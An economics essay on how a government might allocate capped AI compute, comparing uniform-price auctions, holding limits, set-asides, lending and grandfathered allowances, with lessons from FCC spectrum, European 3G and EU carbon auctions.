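When all winners pay the same price, a large bidder can save money by asking for fewer units. Suppose a firm is about to win *n* units at price *p*, and bidding for one more would raise the price by *d*. If a unit is worth *v* to the firm, the extra one brings in *v − p − d*. But the firm also pays *d* more for each of the *n* units that it would have won anyway. The extra unit is worth bidding for only if

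*v − p − d > nd*

A firm bidding for its first unit has *n* = 0 and no reason to understate its demand, but a firm buying 60 units pays $3 million more if the price rises by $50,000.

In the example, A earns nothing by bidding honestly, because it pays exactly what its units are worth. Suppose A bids for only 44 units while the others still bid honestly. The others can buy more units as the price falls, and the auction clears at $2.5 million a unit, where B buys 32, C 16 and D 8. A makes a profit of 44 × $1.5 million = $66 million, which is about the most it can get this way. Public revenue falls from $400 million to $250 million.

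The total value rises, however, from $475 million to $520 million, because A has left units to firms that earn more from them. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the attractions of a single price, since large bidders who hold back, bidding for fewer units than they want, leave more for smaller rivals. But holding back can also lower the total value. If no firm were short of cash, B could bid for 39 units instead of 60, which would cut the price from $5 million to $4 million and raise B's profit from $60 million to $78 million. C would get 30 units and A would get 1, and the total value would fall from $680 million to $658 million. A conglomerate that wants to keep compute away from its rivals may not hold back at all.

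Plenty of evidence shows that real bidders do this. Ausubel and colleagues describe how PageNet, a paging company in the FCC's first auction, cut its bidding from three large licences to two, although the price of a third was still below its value to the company. In Germany in 1999, two mobile operators split ten blocks of spectrum equally after only two rounds. A year later, Deutsche Telekom instead kept bidding for three blocks for some 40 rounds after it could probably have settled for two. It ended up with two anyway, at an extra cost of about $2 billion.

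*Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) found that bidders held back demand significantly less when there were more bidders or more units. A compute auction would have many units but few large bidders, so holding back could be a serious problem. Frequent sales might make it worse. The EU auctions emissions allowances at least weekly so that less is at stake in each sale, which makes sense with thousands of polluters. Five large buyers of compute who bid against each other every week could learn each other's habits and punish anyone who bid too aggressively.

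An authority could instead charge winners what they bid. Holding back would then no longer directly lower the price a firm pays for its other units, but every firm would try to bid just above the clearing price, and large firms are better at guessing that price. Ausubel and colleagues show that neither rule is always better for revenue or for total value. When the US Treasury tried a single price in some of its bond auctions, the share bought by the five largest bidders fell by ten percentage points. This is a fairly good reason to keep the single price for compute. A minimum price would protect the revenue. With a minimum of $4 million, A would gain nothing by holding back.

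### Results from spectrum auctions

The FCC's first auction sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million over five days in July 1994, as Cramton reports in *Money Out of Thin Air* (1995). The first round drew more than $100 million, far more than most people had expected, according to CBO's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997). Within three years, winning bids across FCC auctions totalled more than $20 billion. Similar licences in the first auction sold for almost the same price, on average within 0.3% of the mean, so bidders moved to whichever licence was cheapest.

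High revenue doesn't prove that the licences went to the right firms, though. Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, tried to measure this for the "C block" auction of 1995–96, which divided the continental United States into 480 small licences. The auction ran for 184 rounds, and 85 of the 255 bidders won licences. Bids can mislead when firms hold back, so Fox and Bajari relied instead on which firms won which licences. They assumed that no two winners could have raised their combined value by swapping a pair of licences, and estimated the valuations that would make this true. They found that neighbouring licences were worth considerably more together.

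| Allocation | Estimated value (index) |
|---|---|
| Every licence to a different bidder | 0.17 |
| The actual auction | 0.52 |
| Four large regional licences | 0.77 |
| The whole country to the largest winner | 0.90 |

The auction did three times as well as scattering the licences, which is roughly what the FCC's earlier lotteries would have done. But four regional licences would have done 48% better than the auction. Fox and Bajari suspect that firms won too little partly because they feared retaliation for bidding on rivals' licences, although tight budgets may have had the same effect.

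These figures deserve some caution because the index uses the size of a firm's deposit as a sign of how much it valued licences, so a firm's optimism could look like efficiency. The largest winner, NextWave, had the largest deposit and later went bankrupt, and many others also failed to pay the FCC. The index also leaves out the benefits to customers, so the high score for a single national owner does not show whether a monopoly would be good for them. The safest lesson for compute is that an authority selling allowances in small lots should let a lab bid for a package, such as 20 units or none.

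The British auction of 3G mobile licences in 2000 is probably the most famous success. Thirteen firms competed for five licences over 150 rounds, and the government raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of national income. The press had predicted £2 billion to £5 billion. Binmore and Klemperer led the team of economists that advised the government, so they are judging their own work, but the contrast with other countries that year is hard to dismiss.

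| Country | Month (2000) | Bidders | Licences | Revenue per head (Britain = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March–April | 13 | 5 | 100 |
| Netherlands | July | 6 | 5 | under 30 |
| Germany | July–August | 7 | 4 to 6 | 94 |
| Italy | October | 6 | 5 | under 40 |
| Austria | November | 6 | 4 to 6 | under 17 |
| Switzerland | November–December | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Investors lost some enthusiasm for 3G during the year, which explains part of the decline but not the Dutch result. The German auction, held only weeks after the Dutch one, raised nearly as much per head as the British auction. Klemperer mostly blames a lack of competition. The Netherlands had five established operators and five licences, so outsiders saw little chance of winning and several partnered with the established operators. The one remaining newcomer stopped bidding after a rival threatened to sue it. In Switzerland, the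 number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale, and the government had set a very low minimum price.

Austria's spectrum auction is the closest parallel to a compute auction, because firms could choose how much to buy. The government offered twelve blocks, and six firms took part. A week before the auction, the largest operator told the press that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others behaved similarly. Bidding stopped soon after it began, and each firm got two. Five AI companies could divide up compute in a similar way. Sealed bids would prevent them from signalling during the auction, but they could still signal through the press beforehand.

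### Carbon auctions today

The EU now routinely auctions carbon allowances. *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, counts 213 auctions in 2025, which sold 589 million allowances for €43.2 billion, or about €200 million per auction. Bidders asked for 68% more allowances than were on sale. EEX's *EU ETS Auctions* lists about 531 million allowances for 2026.

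Few firms take part directly. The system covers more than 10,000 installations, but an average auction had 24 bidders, and ten buyers took almost 90% of the year's allowances. This concentration is less worrying because many of the buyers are banks and traders acting for others. Firms traded 13.8 billion allowances in 2025, more than 20 times the number auctioned, so a small factory can buy from an intermediary. A university could get compute allowances in the same way if the authority let banks hold them.

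### The case for selling allowances

An auction requires less of officials than other methods do. To assign D its 30 units administratively, officials would have to know that the start-up could earn $9 million from each, and every applicant would have an incentive to claim the same. In an auction, a firm that exaggerates in its bid risks paying more than the units are worth to it. Even well-informed advisers can be wrong about value. Binmore and Klemperer were told that one of the three smaller British licences was worth a little less than the other two, but the bidding showed otherwise.

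Auctions are also open and quick to run. Everyone can see why a firm lost, and several losing bidders in Britain complimented the government on the process. Spain and Sweden awarded their 3G licences by comparing business plans, and both faced lawsuits and long political disputes. The FCC's hearings, in which officials compared rival applicants, had similar problems. Preparing an auction takes longer than running it. Britain began planning in 1997 for a sale in 2000. Binmore and Klemperer think that using an off-the-shelf design is the worst mistake a government can make, but a government that imposed a compute cap in an emergency would have little time to design its own auction.

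An auction also raises money for the government. Britain's earlier mobile operators initially paid only about £40,000 for their licences, while the cheapest 3G licence cost around £4 billion. Auction revenue can replace taxes, which discourage work and investment. Binmore and Klemperer give 33 cents as a typical estimate of the damage from each extra dollar of tax. At that rate, using the $400 million in the example to cut taxes would save the economy about $130 million.

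Governments have used auction revenue in different ways. Britain used it to pay off some of its national debt. The EU's member states receive much of the carbon revenue, and the EU reserves some allowances for particular funds. The European Commission's *Revised 2025 and 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published* (2025), for example, assigned the proceeds of 50 million allowances in 2025 to a fund for households that struggle with energy and transport costs. Those allowances were worth about €3.7 billion at that year's average price. A government that sold compute allowances, as in Plan A, could spend the revenue on safety research or compute for universities, or share it among citizens.

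A treasury that depends on auction revenue may want to sell more allowances. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU decided to raise €20 billion for its energy programme from extra carbon auctions between 2023 and 2026, partly by selling allowances earlier than planned. Selling carbon allowances early mainly changes when firms emit, but if a compute cap is meant to delay dangerous AI systems, selling its allowances early could let developers build those systems sooner. The body that sets the number of allowances should therefore probably not also spend the revenue.

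### Would customers pay for the high bids?

Mobile operators warned that paying billions for licences would mean higher prices for their customers. Binmore and Klemperer reply that the fee is a sunk cost. Once a firm has paid it, the most profitable price is the same as if the licence had been free. If the government refunded every fee ten years later, a sensible operator would keep the money rather than cut its prices. Similarly, a builder who inherited land doesn't sell the house on it for less than the market price.

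Allowances that a firm buys every year aren't sunk costs in this sense, because the firm can buy fewer next year. The conclusion still holds, because firms charge customers for the market value of allowances even when they get them free, as they did in the Goeree experiment. The cap makes AI services more expensive, and the auction determines who gets the extra money.

However, prices do rise if firms pay the government a share of their sales, because each sale becomes less profitable. Large fees can also give firms a common excuse for raising prices together. Binmore and Klemperer consider this a small risk, and worry more that regulators will believe the industry's argument and allow higher charges. An auction could also change prices by changing who competes. If A won nearly everything, customers would face something close to a monopoly.

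The effect on investment is harder to dismiss. In the example, B, C and D spend all their cash on allowances, so they have nothing left to hire researchers or test their models. Binmore and Klemperer doubt that firms pass up many highly profitable investments for lack of funds. But in the spectrum auctions, many C block winners couldn't raise enough money both to pay the FCC and to build a network. AI labs that already spend more than they earn could be in a similar position if investors lost confidence.

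A compute auction would also be harder on existing users than the 3G sales were. Some operators complained that the government was forcing them to bid. Binmore and Klemperer replied that no European country had offered fewer 3G licences than it had operators, and that newcomers with nothing to protect had set the prices. The operators kept their existing networks. Under the compute cap in the example, firms that use 200 units today would compete for 100, and those that lost would have to switch off machines they had already paid for.

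## How auctions favour wealthy bidders, and what limits it

In the auction of 100 units, the conglomerate A won 65 and the start-up D won 5, although D earns more than twice as much from each unit. A won more because it had more cash. The example leaves out foreclosure value, the gain from keeping a unit away from rivals. Real conglomerates may bid extra because of it. Better access to loans would help D against a firm that merely has more cash, but less against one that will pay extra to keep D out.

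### Who would lend to a bidder short of cash

At $4 million a unit, D needs $120 million for 30 units and has $20 million. It would earn $270 million from them, so a lender who believed D could safely advance the rest. Suppose a more doubtful lender finances a unit at $4 million and thinks there is a probability *q* that D will earn $9 million from it. Otherwise D earns nothing. To break even, the lender has to ask for a repayment of 4/*q*. D can't repay more than 9, so it gets the loan only if

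*4/q ≤ 9*, which means *q* is at least 44%.

Collateral lowers the *q* the lender needs to break even. If the lender learned halfway through the year that D had failed, and could sell the unused half of the allowance for $2 million, it would break even at a *q* of 2/7, or about 29%. If the authority bans resale or can cancel allowances at will, the threshold returns to 44%.

Lenders have recently lent freely to firms that build data centres. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect companies to pay for AI investment less from operating cash flow and more from debt, with private credit funds playing a rapidly growing role. For example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a company in 2025 to develop a data centre in Louisiana. It raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund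 AI?* The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such deals "shadow borrowing" because the debt largely stays off the technology companies' balance sheets.

Leading labs benefit from this indirectly. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But its compute commitments include $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) on Anthropic's draft share prospectus. Some of this credit is less secure than it looks. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depend on a supplier's own financing, facilities or approvals, or come with a right to terminate. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute in a single quarter.

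These loans pay for buildings and chips, which a lender can seize and rent to someone else. An allowance that expires in December is much weaker security, so lenders would probably fund B, the leading lab, long before D. If B could borrow freely but C and D couldn't, B would take 60 units, 40 more than before, and the total value would rise by $80 million, from $475 million to $555 million. If D could borrow as well, its 25 extra units would add another $125 million, bringing the total to the maximum of $680 million. Lending to D would therefore add more value than lending to B, even though D would find it harder to get a loan.

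### Instalments, discounts and reserved licences

When the US Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, it worried that they would favour incumbents with steady revenue over start-ups, according to *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, a brief that the US Department of Justice (DOJ) filed with the Supreme Court. The FCC therefore reserved two of its six blocks of mobile licences, including the C block, for small businesses and similar applicants (a set-aside). It also let small businesses pay in instalments over the life of the licence.

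NextWave, the largest winner in the C block, bid $4.74 billion for 63 licences in 1996. When it and other winners struggled to raise the money, the FCC suspended their payments and offered ways to restructure the debt, but refused to forgive most of it because that would have been unfair to firms that had bid less. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998, on the day it had to choose an option. A bankruptcy court ruled that NextWave could keep the licences for about $1 billion. An appeals court reversed this ruling, and the FCC declared the licences cancelled and auctioned the spectrum again for $15.85 billion.

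But another appeals court ruled in June 2001 that the FCC had no right to cancel the licences, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2003, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*. Justice Breyer dissented, asking why the government alone should be unable to repossess something when the buyer stops paying (UPI, 2003).

NextWave's bid looked far too high in 1998 and very low in 2001. Instalments let a firm gamble on such swings. Suppose a unit will turn out to be worth either $9 million or $1 million, with equal odds. A firm that has to pay in full will bid at most the average, $5 million. A firm that puts down 10%, and can walk away from the rest, will pay the other 90% only if the unit turns out to be valuable. At a price of *p*, its expected profit is

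*½(9 − 0.9p) − 0.1p = 4.5 − 0.55p*

This is positive up to a price of about $8.2 million. Instalments do help a sound start-up, but they help a reckless one more.

The FCC now requires auction winners to pay quickly. In its June 2026 auction, winners had until 13 July to pay 20% and until 27 July to pay the rest, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). If a firm defaults and the FCC resells the licence, the firm owes any shortfall between its bid and the later winning bid, plus 20% of the lower of the two.

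A compute authority could be more lenient at little risk by collecting payment each month before handing over that month's allowances. D would owe $10 million a month for 30 units a year at $4 million each. Its cash would cover two months, and it could then pay from the $22.5 million a month its compute earns. This would solve D's problem if its revenue arrived promptly. But a lab that trains a model for a year before selling anything would run out of cash in the third month. The authority would also need a deposit, or firms would abandon their purchases whenever the market price fell.

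Discounts for small firms can also attract bidders financed by large companies. In a 2014 auction, the FCC offered 25% off to firms with average revenue of no more than $15 million a year. Two companies, Northstar and SNR, formed just in time to apply, made winning bids of $13.3 billion and claimed discounts worth about $3.3 billion. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett, 2022), DISH, a telecommunications company with average revenue of more than $13 billion a year, held 85% of each company and financed about 98% of their bids.

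The two companies described DISH's stakes as non-controlling, but their contracts put DISH in charge of building and running their networks, and they couldn't pay an employee more than $200,000 without its permission. Each had a single 30-day window in which it could sell itself to DISH and clear its debt. If it didn't, it would owe billions within two years with almost no revenue. The FCC denied the discounts, and the court upheld the decision. The companies still bought some of the licences but defaulted on others.

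When the FCC resold the returned licences in 2026, the three largest carriers won 194 of the 200 on offer, and Verizon alone accounted for 88.5% of the spending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending* (2026). Verizon's success doesn't prove foreclosure, since one analyst had expected it to need the spectrum more than its two main rivals did. But discounts for small and rural bidders did little to spread the licences around, totalling only $541,250 against winning bids of $3.57 billion, as FCC's *Auction 113* shows.

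Even if nobody abuses the discount, it does little for D. With 25% off a price of $4 million, D can buy 6.7 units with its $20 million instead of 5. It would need a discount of 83% to afford all 30.

A set-aside works better in the example. Suppose the authority sells 30 of the 100 units in a separate auction for C, D and E. The price there falls to $2 million a unit, and C buys 20 units and D buys 10, provided they bid slightly more than E. In the main auction, A buys 50 units and B buys 20 at $4 million each. Total value rises from $475 million to $510 million, and revenue falls from $400 million to $340 million.

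### Paying to keep compute from rivals

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist may outbid a newcomer. They wrote about patents, but the argument applies to any right that a rival needs. Suppose an AI service costs nothing to run, and customers will buy one unit at a price of $11, two at $10, and so on. A monopolist earns the most, $36, by selling 6 units at $6. If a newcomer gets the right to compete, each firm sells 4 units at $4 and earns $16.

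The newcomer will therefore bid at most $16 for the right. The monopolist would lose $20 if the newcomer won, so it will bid up to $20, even if it has no use for the right itself. More generally, if *M* is the monopoly profit and *I* and *N* are what the incumbent and the newcomer would earn as competitors, the incumbent outbids the newcomer when

*M − I > N*, or *M > I + N*.

This is usually true, because competitors take sales from each other by cutting prices. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note, the argument implies that some monopolists will own patents that they neither use nor license. The customers, who pay $6 instead of $4, do not bid in the auction.

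Other economists soon found limits to Gilbert and Newbery's argument. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) pointed out that the argument assumes the winner can't sell the patent. If the winner can sell, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race. But this may not help customers. In the example, a newcomer could sell the right to compete to the monopolist for $18, leaving both better off than if they competed. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* considered research that might fail. A monopolist may then invest less than a newcomer, because a new product would partly replace profits it already earns. A compute auction has no such uncertainty about who gets the right, so Gilbert and Newbery's version fits it better.

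Unlike a single patent, compute comes in many units, so a firm can buy most of them and leave some to others. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models a market in which identical firms compete for a fixed amount of capacity, and each unit goes to the firm that values it most. The firms then sell the same product to the same customers. At first, a firm values each extra unit less than the one before. But once it has more capacity than it wants to use, another unit is valuable because it leaves less for rivals that are already short. This value rises with each unit, so a firm that gets far enough ahead has a growing incentive to keep buying.

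Whether a firm gains by hoarding compute depends on how scarce compute is. Suppose each unit of the AI service needs one unit of compute. If only 6 units of compute exist, two firms will sell 6 units of service at $6 each however they divide the compute, and neither gains by hoarding. If 8 units exist and each firm gets 4, they earn $32 between them. But one firm with all 8 units would use 6, leave 2 idle and earn $36, so it can outbid the other. Customers would then get the same 6 units of service at the same price as if the 2 extra units of compute didn't exist.

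In the full model, where costs rise with output, the hoarder doesn't take all the capacity, and smaller firms survive. Output still drops suddenly once capacity passes a certain threshold. Eső and colleagues found that this drop occurs even with an unlimited number of firms, and that a uniform-price auction gives the same allocation. Under a cap that halved present compute use, firms would probably use nearly everything they bought. Hoarding would be more likely if the cap were loose, or if demand for AI fell while the cap stayed the same.

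A firm can also foreclose its rivals by buying compute that it does use. Suppose keeping a unit from its rivals is worth slightly over $1 million to A. A now bids slightly over $5 million per unit, and the price rises to about $5 million. C drops out because it can't earn more than $5 million from a unit. B can afford 16 units and D can afford 4, so A takes about 80. A pays about $400 million for units that earn it only $320 million. The total value falls from $475 million to $452 million, but the government could easily mistake this for a success because its revenue rises from $400 million to about $500 million.

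Nobody has measured the foreclosure value of compute, but it might be modest. If several conglomerates would benefit from a lab's exclusion, each would prefer that another paid for it. McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, concluded that small firms tend to win auctions for capacity. According to Eső and colleagues, however, that result holds when at least two large firms compete for one additional unit, but not when all the capacity is sold at once. *Making Auctions for Transport Capacity to Roll*, a study of rail slots, similarly found that an unrestricted incumbent can block entry in a single sale but may let a newcomer in if the sale takes place in stages. This is an argument for selling compute in smaller batches, although doing so increases the risk of collusion.

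Burguet and Sákovics (2017), in *Competitive foreclosure*, found that firms' attempts to foreclose rivals can offset some of the harm from market power, because the firms bid up the price of an input and buy more of it in total. A binding compute cap rules out this benefit, since a higher price can't increase the supply.

### Limits on how much one firm may hold

Foreclosure became a practical question before the FCC's sale of low-frequency spectrum, which reaches further into buildings and across the countryside. Verizon and AT&T already held 78% of such spectrum. The *Ex Parte Submission of the United States Department of Justice* (2013) advised the FCC to make sure that the two smaller national carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, had a chance to buy some. It argued that a high bid from a dominant carrier might reflect "foreclosure value" rather than "use value", and that only use value benefits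 customers.

The lawyers usually preferred to judge deals one by one, but for auctions they recommended clear rules announced in advance, possibly including caps on how much a carrier could hold. A carrier's bid for one licence depends on which others it may keep, so it needs to know the limit before it bids. The FCC later reserved part of the spectrum in its 2016–17 auction for carriers that held little of it, and T-Mobile was the largest buyer.

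Suppose the compute authority limits each firm to 40 units. A can now buy only 40, which leaves 60 for B, C and D, who have $140 million between them. The price falls to $140 million/60, or about $2.33 million a unit. B gets 34 units, C gets 17 and D gets 9. The total value rises to about $529 million, and revenue falls to about $233 million. Even A gains from the limit, because it pays $93 million for units that earn it $160 million, when before it only broke even.

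The limit's effect depends on whether the smaller firms can borrow and on how much A will pay to exclude them:

| A's highest bid per unit ($ million) | Firms short of cash: no limit | Firms short of cash: limit of 40 | Firms can borrow: no limit | Firms can borrow: limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 475 | 529 | 680 | 660 |
| Just over 5 | 452 | 529 | 670 | 630 |
| Just over 6 | 417 | 529 | 550 | 610 |

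*Total value in $ million.*

When firms are short of cash, the limit always helps, and A's wish to exclude its rivals no longer matters because A buys 40 units in any case. When firms can borrow, the limit helps only if A places a high value on excluding its rivals. Otherwise it mainly moves units from B to firms that earn less from them.

Defenders of the large carriers made similar objections to the DOJ's advice. Marx (2013), a former FCC chief economist whose study Verizon published, argued that theory and evidence contradicted the claimed risk of foreclosure and that bidding limits would reduce revenue. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, said foreclosure value did not justify favouring weaker carriers. Technology Liberation Front's *DOJ Spectrum Plan Is Not Supported by Economic Theory or FCC Findings* (2013) called the plan "inherently discriminatory".

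Limits can waste capacity. The DOJ itself acknowledged that doubling a carrier's spectrum can sometimes more than double its capacity, though it expected such gains to taper off. The same may be true of compute, since a firm with 40 units can't do a training run that needs 50, although regulators who cap compute might welcome that. A limit can also waste capacity when combined with a minimum price. If the authority combined the 40-unit limit with a minimum of $4 million, the firms would buy only 75 units. The other 25 would go unused, and the total value would be $375 million, far less than with no limit.

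A limit that is too tight also protects weak firms. With a limit of 30 units, B couldn't spend all its cash, the price would fall to $2 million, and E would get 10 units even though it makes the worst use of them. The total would be $510 million.

The lost revenue is also a serious cost. Compared with the auction in which A bids $4 million, the 40-unit limit adds $54 million of value but reduces government revenue by $167 million. Using Binmore and Klemperer's figure of 33 cents of economic damage per dollar of tax, replacing that revenue costs the economy about $55 million, which cancels the gain. The 30-unit set-aside does better, because it adds $35 million of value and replacing the lost revenue costs the economy only $20 million.

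The best reply is that these totals count only what firms earn. In the case of the AI monopolist, competition cuts the price from $6 to $4, and customers gain more than the firms lose. The DOJ expected challengers to make the most valuable use of new spectrum, unless the leaders could show that they used their existing spectrum efficiently and still needed more. After a year of criticism, it told the FCC that the risk of foreclosure was not merely theoretical, according to Next TV's *DOJ Reiterates Support for Low-Band Auction Rules*. Limits can also attract bidders who would otherwise expect to lose. For example, Britain allowed each firm only one 3G licence and reserved the largest for a newcomer, and nine newcomers bid.

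An effective limit has to cover what a firm holds after resale as well as what it buys at auction. Otherwise A could buy C's 17 units after the auction by offering slightly over $5 million each. The limit also has to cover compute that a firm controls through others, as DISH controlled Northstar and SNR. Control would be hard to judge in AI, where Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also supply its compute. If the authority counted Anthropic's allowances towards its investors' limits, an independent lab could lose access to compute because of who financed it. If the authority ignored such ties, a conglomerate at its limit could pay for a lab's allowances and bargain for influence over how the lab used them.

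## Free allowances based on past use

Under grandfathering, the authority sets each firm's baseline at the amount of compute it used in some past period, then gives every firm the same fraction of its baseline as a free allowance. Governments have started many trading systems this way, including Europe's carbon market and several large fisheries. The method favours incumbents, and how much harm this does depends a good deal on who keeps the records and what happens to firms that arrive later.

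### The same cut for everyone

The formula is

*allowance = reduction factor × baseline*

where the reduction factor is the cap divided by the sum of all baselines. The five firms in the example used 200 units and the cap is 100, so the factor is 0.5.

| Firm | Baseline (units) | Free allowance (units) | Worth at $4 million a unit ($ million) | Units used after resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the conglomerate | 100 | 50 | 200 | 15 |
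| B, the leading lab | 60 | 30 | 120 | 50 |
| C, the smaller lab | 30 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| D, the start-up | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| E, the newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 400 | 100 |

If the law forbids resale, the total value is $500 million. If it allows resale but nobody can borrow, B, C and D spend all their cash on A's units at $4 million each, and the total rises to $575 million.

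Both figures are higher than the $475 million the auction produced when firms couldn't borrow. In the auction, the smaller firms spent their cash on their first few units. Under grandfathering, they get some units free and can spend the cash on more. If every firm could borrow, an auction and grandfathering with resale would both reach $680 million, so grandfathering has this advantage only because firms can't borrow.

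Grandfathering also costs the public money. The free allowances are worth $400 million a year, the same amount the auction raised, and half of that goes to A. Replacing the revenue through taxes would cost the economy about $130 million, based on Binmore and Klemperer's figure for the damage that taxes do. That is more than the $100 million that grandfathering gained.

E gets no free units, which happens to be right because E would make poor use of compute. But the formula doesn't depend on how well anyone would use compute. If E could earn $12 million from each unit, it would still get none free, and its $20 million in cash would buy only 5.

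Past use is also hard to establish. If the five leading labs shared a cap in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the range for Google DeepMind is so wide that its share could be anywhere from 18% to 36%, even with the other four labs at their medians. The authority could demand the company's own logs, but the company would gain from every extra unit it reported.

### Padding the record

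Suppose A learns that a cap is coming and raises its recorded use from 100 units to 150 by running pointless jobs. The baselines now add up to 250, so the factor falls to 0.4. A gets 60 allowances, B gets 24, C gets 12 and D gets 4. A gains 10 units that would have gone to the others, and the total value falls by $20 million, with or without resale.

At $4 million a unit, A's extra allowances are worth $40 million a year. A had to pad its record by 50 units to get them, so the padding pays if it costs less than $0.8 million a unit. If the same baseline determines allowances for five years, the threshold rises to $4 million a unit. Long-lasting allowances are good for builders, but they also make it worth spending more to distort the baseline.

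Small firms have an even stronger incentive per unit. If the cap is *K*, a firm's baseline is *b* and the other baselines add up to *R*, the firm receives

*K × b / (b + R)*

One padded unit gives A about 0.25 extra allowances and D about 0.47. A gains less per unit because its padding lowers the factor that applies to its own large baseline, but it has many more machines to pad with.

If every firm pads its record by half, the baselines add up to 300, the factor falls to one-third, and each firm gets the same number of allowances as if none had padded. The firms have wasted the electricity they used to pad their records, but any firm that hadn't padded would have received fewer allowances. The outcome is worse if the authority announces the factor in advance and lets the total depend on the baselines. With a factor of 0.5 and A's padded record, it would hand out 125 allowances despite a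 cap of 100.

Firms in other industries have raised output to get larger quotas. China based its national limit on HFCs, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, mainly on output in 2020–22, and divided production quotas among manufacturers according to their output in those years. During that period, the manufacturers built new capacity and sold refrigerant at or below cost. Prices rose sharply once the quotas took effect in 2024. American fisheries managers often publish a "control date", after which catches may not count towards a future quota, to discourage fishers from rushing to build up a catch history.

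Carbon credits have produced a more extreme case. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied projects that could earn credits for destroying waste gases from factories. Once they could earn more credits by producing more waste gas, all the projects increased production to unprecedented levels. These credits rewarded emissions cuts, unlike grandfathered allowances, but both create the same incentive to inflate the baseline.

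The usual way to keep companies from inflating their use to gain allowances is to choose a baseline period that ended before anyone expected a cap. For example, the 1990 law that capped sulphur dioxide from American power plants relied mostly on fuel use in 1985–87. This works well in an industry that changes slowly. In AI, no baseline date avoids both problems, because an old one would give compute to the leaders of two or three years ago and a recent one is easier to inflate.

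Good records from before the cap would help in setting these allowances. Larsen and Dean suggest that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. They want these disclosures to support limits on research, but the logs could also serve as baselines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. The records would need to separate useful work from filler. In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, 7% of the company's compute is idle, and a firm could fill that with meaningless jobs to raise its baseline for little more than the price of the electricity.

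### Europe's first carbon allowances

In the first period of the EU ETS, from 2005 to 2007, each member state wrote a national allocation plan that set its own total and divided it among its factories and power plants. The European Commission could demand cuts, and governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances. Few governments had reliable emissions figures for individual plants, so they collected the figures quickly from the companies, which knew the figures would be used to set their allowances. Many governments also allowed for growth that did not happen.

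A government that gave its factories few free allowances put them at a disadvantage against factories in neighbouring countries. Most governments were therefore generous to manufacturers, and several made power companies bear the shortage of allowances because those companies faced little foreign competition.

In April 2006 countries began publishing verified emissions for 2005, which were lower than the number of allowances. The price roughly halved within days, from around €30 a tonne. Firms couldn't save these allowances for the next period, so any surplus left at the end of 2007 would be worthless, and by then the price was close to zero.

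In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3% below the allowances that governments had given out. Companies may have padded their figures, or they may have cut their emissions, which they had good reason to do while allowances were expensive. After comparing emissions with economic growth and earlier trends, Ellerman and Buchner concluded that both had probably happened. The two effects are hard to separate because nobody had measured the starting point properly.

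A compute treaty could repeat the mistake if each country set its cap by adding up what its own labs needed. The EU replaced its national plans with a single cap in 2013, when it also began to base most of the remaining free allowances on efficiency benchmarks. For compute, it would be safer to fix the total first and then adjust the factor that scales firms' allowances to fit it. Inflated claims would then shift allowances between firms without increasing the total.

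### Who kept the money

Power companies received most of their allowances free, but electricity prices still rose because the companies charged customers for the allowances' market value. Participants in the Goeree experiment did the same.

*CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch generators passed on 60% to 100% of the value of their allowances in electricity prices. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an allowance for one tonne costs €20. Each megawatt-hour then requires €18 of allowances, and the price of electricity rises by about €11 to €18. If the plant gets nine-tenths of its allowances free, it spends only €1.80 per megawatt-hour on the remainder and makes a windfall profit of roughly €9 to €16.

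Some of the extra profit went to nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which sold electricity at the higher price without needing allowances and would have gained just as much under an auction. An auction would have transferred most of the coal and gas plants' windfall to the government.

Free allowances can even make firms richer than they were before the cap. In the earlier example of an AI service that cost nothing to run, two competing firms sold 4 units each at $4 and earned $16 apiece. If a cap allowed 6 units in total and gave each firm 3, the price would rise to $6 and each would earn $18. Even if the cap cut sales in half, the price would rise to $8 and each firm would still earn $16. A cartel would restrict output in the same way, but it would be illegal. Leading labs might therefore have commercial reasons to welcome a cap with free allowances, whatever they think about safety.

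### Rules for newcomers and closures

A newcomer has no past use, so European governments held back some allowances for new plants. This new-entrant reserve also covered large expansions of existing plants. Without it, a new power station would have had to buy every allowance while competing against older stations that got theirs free.

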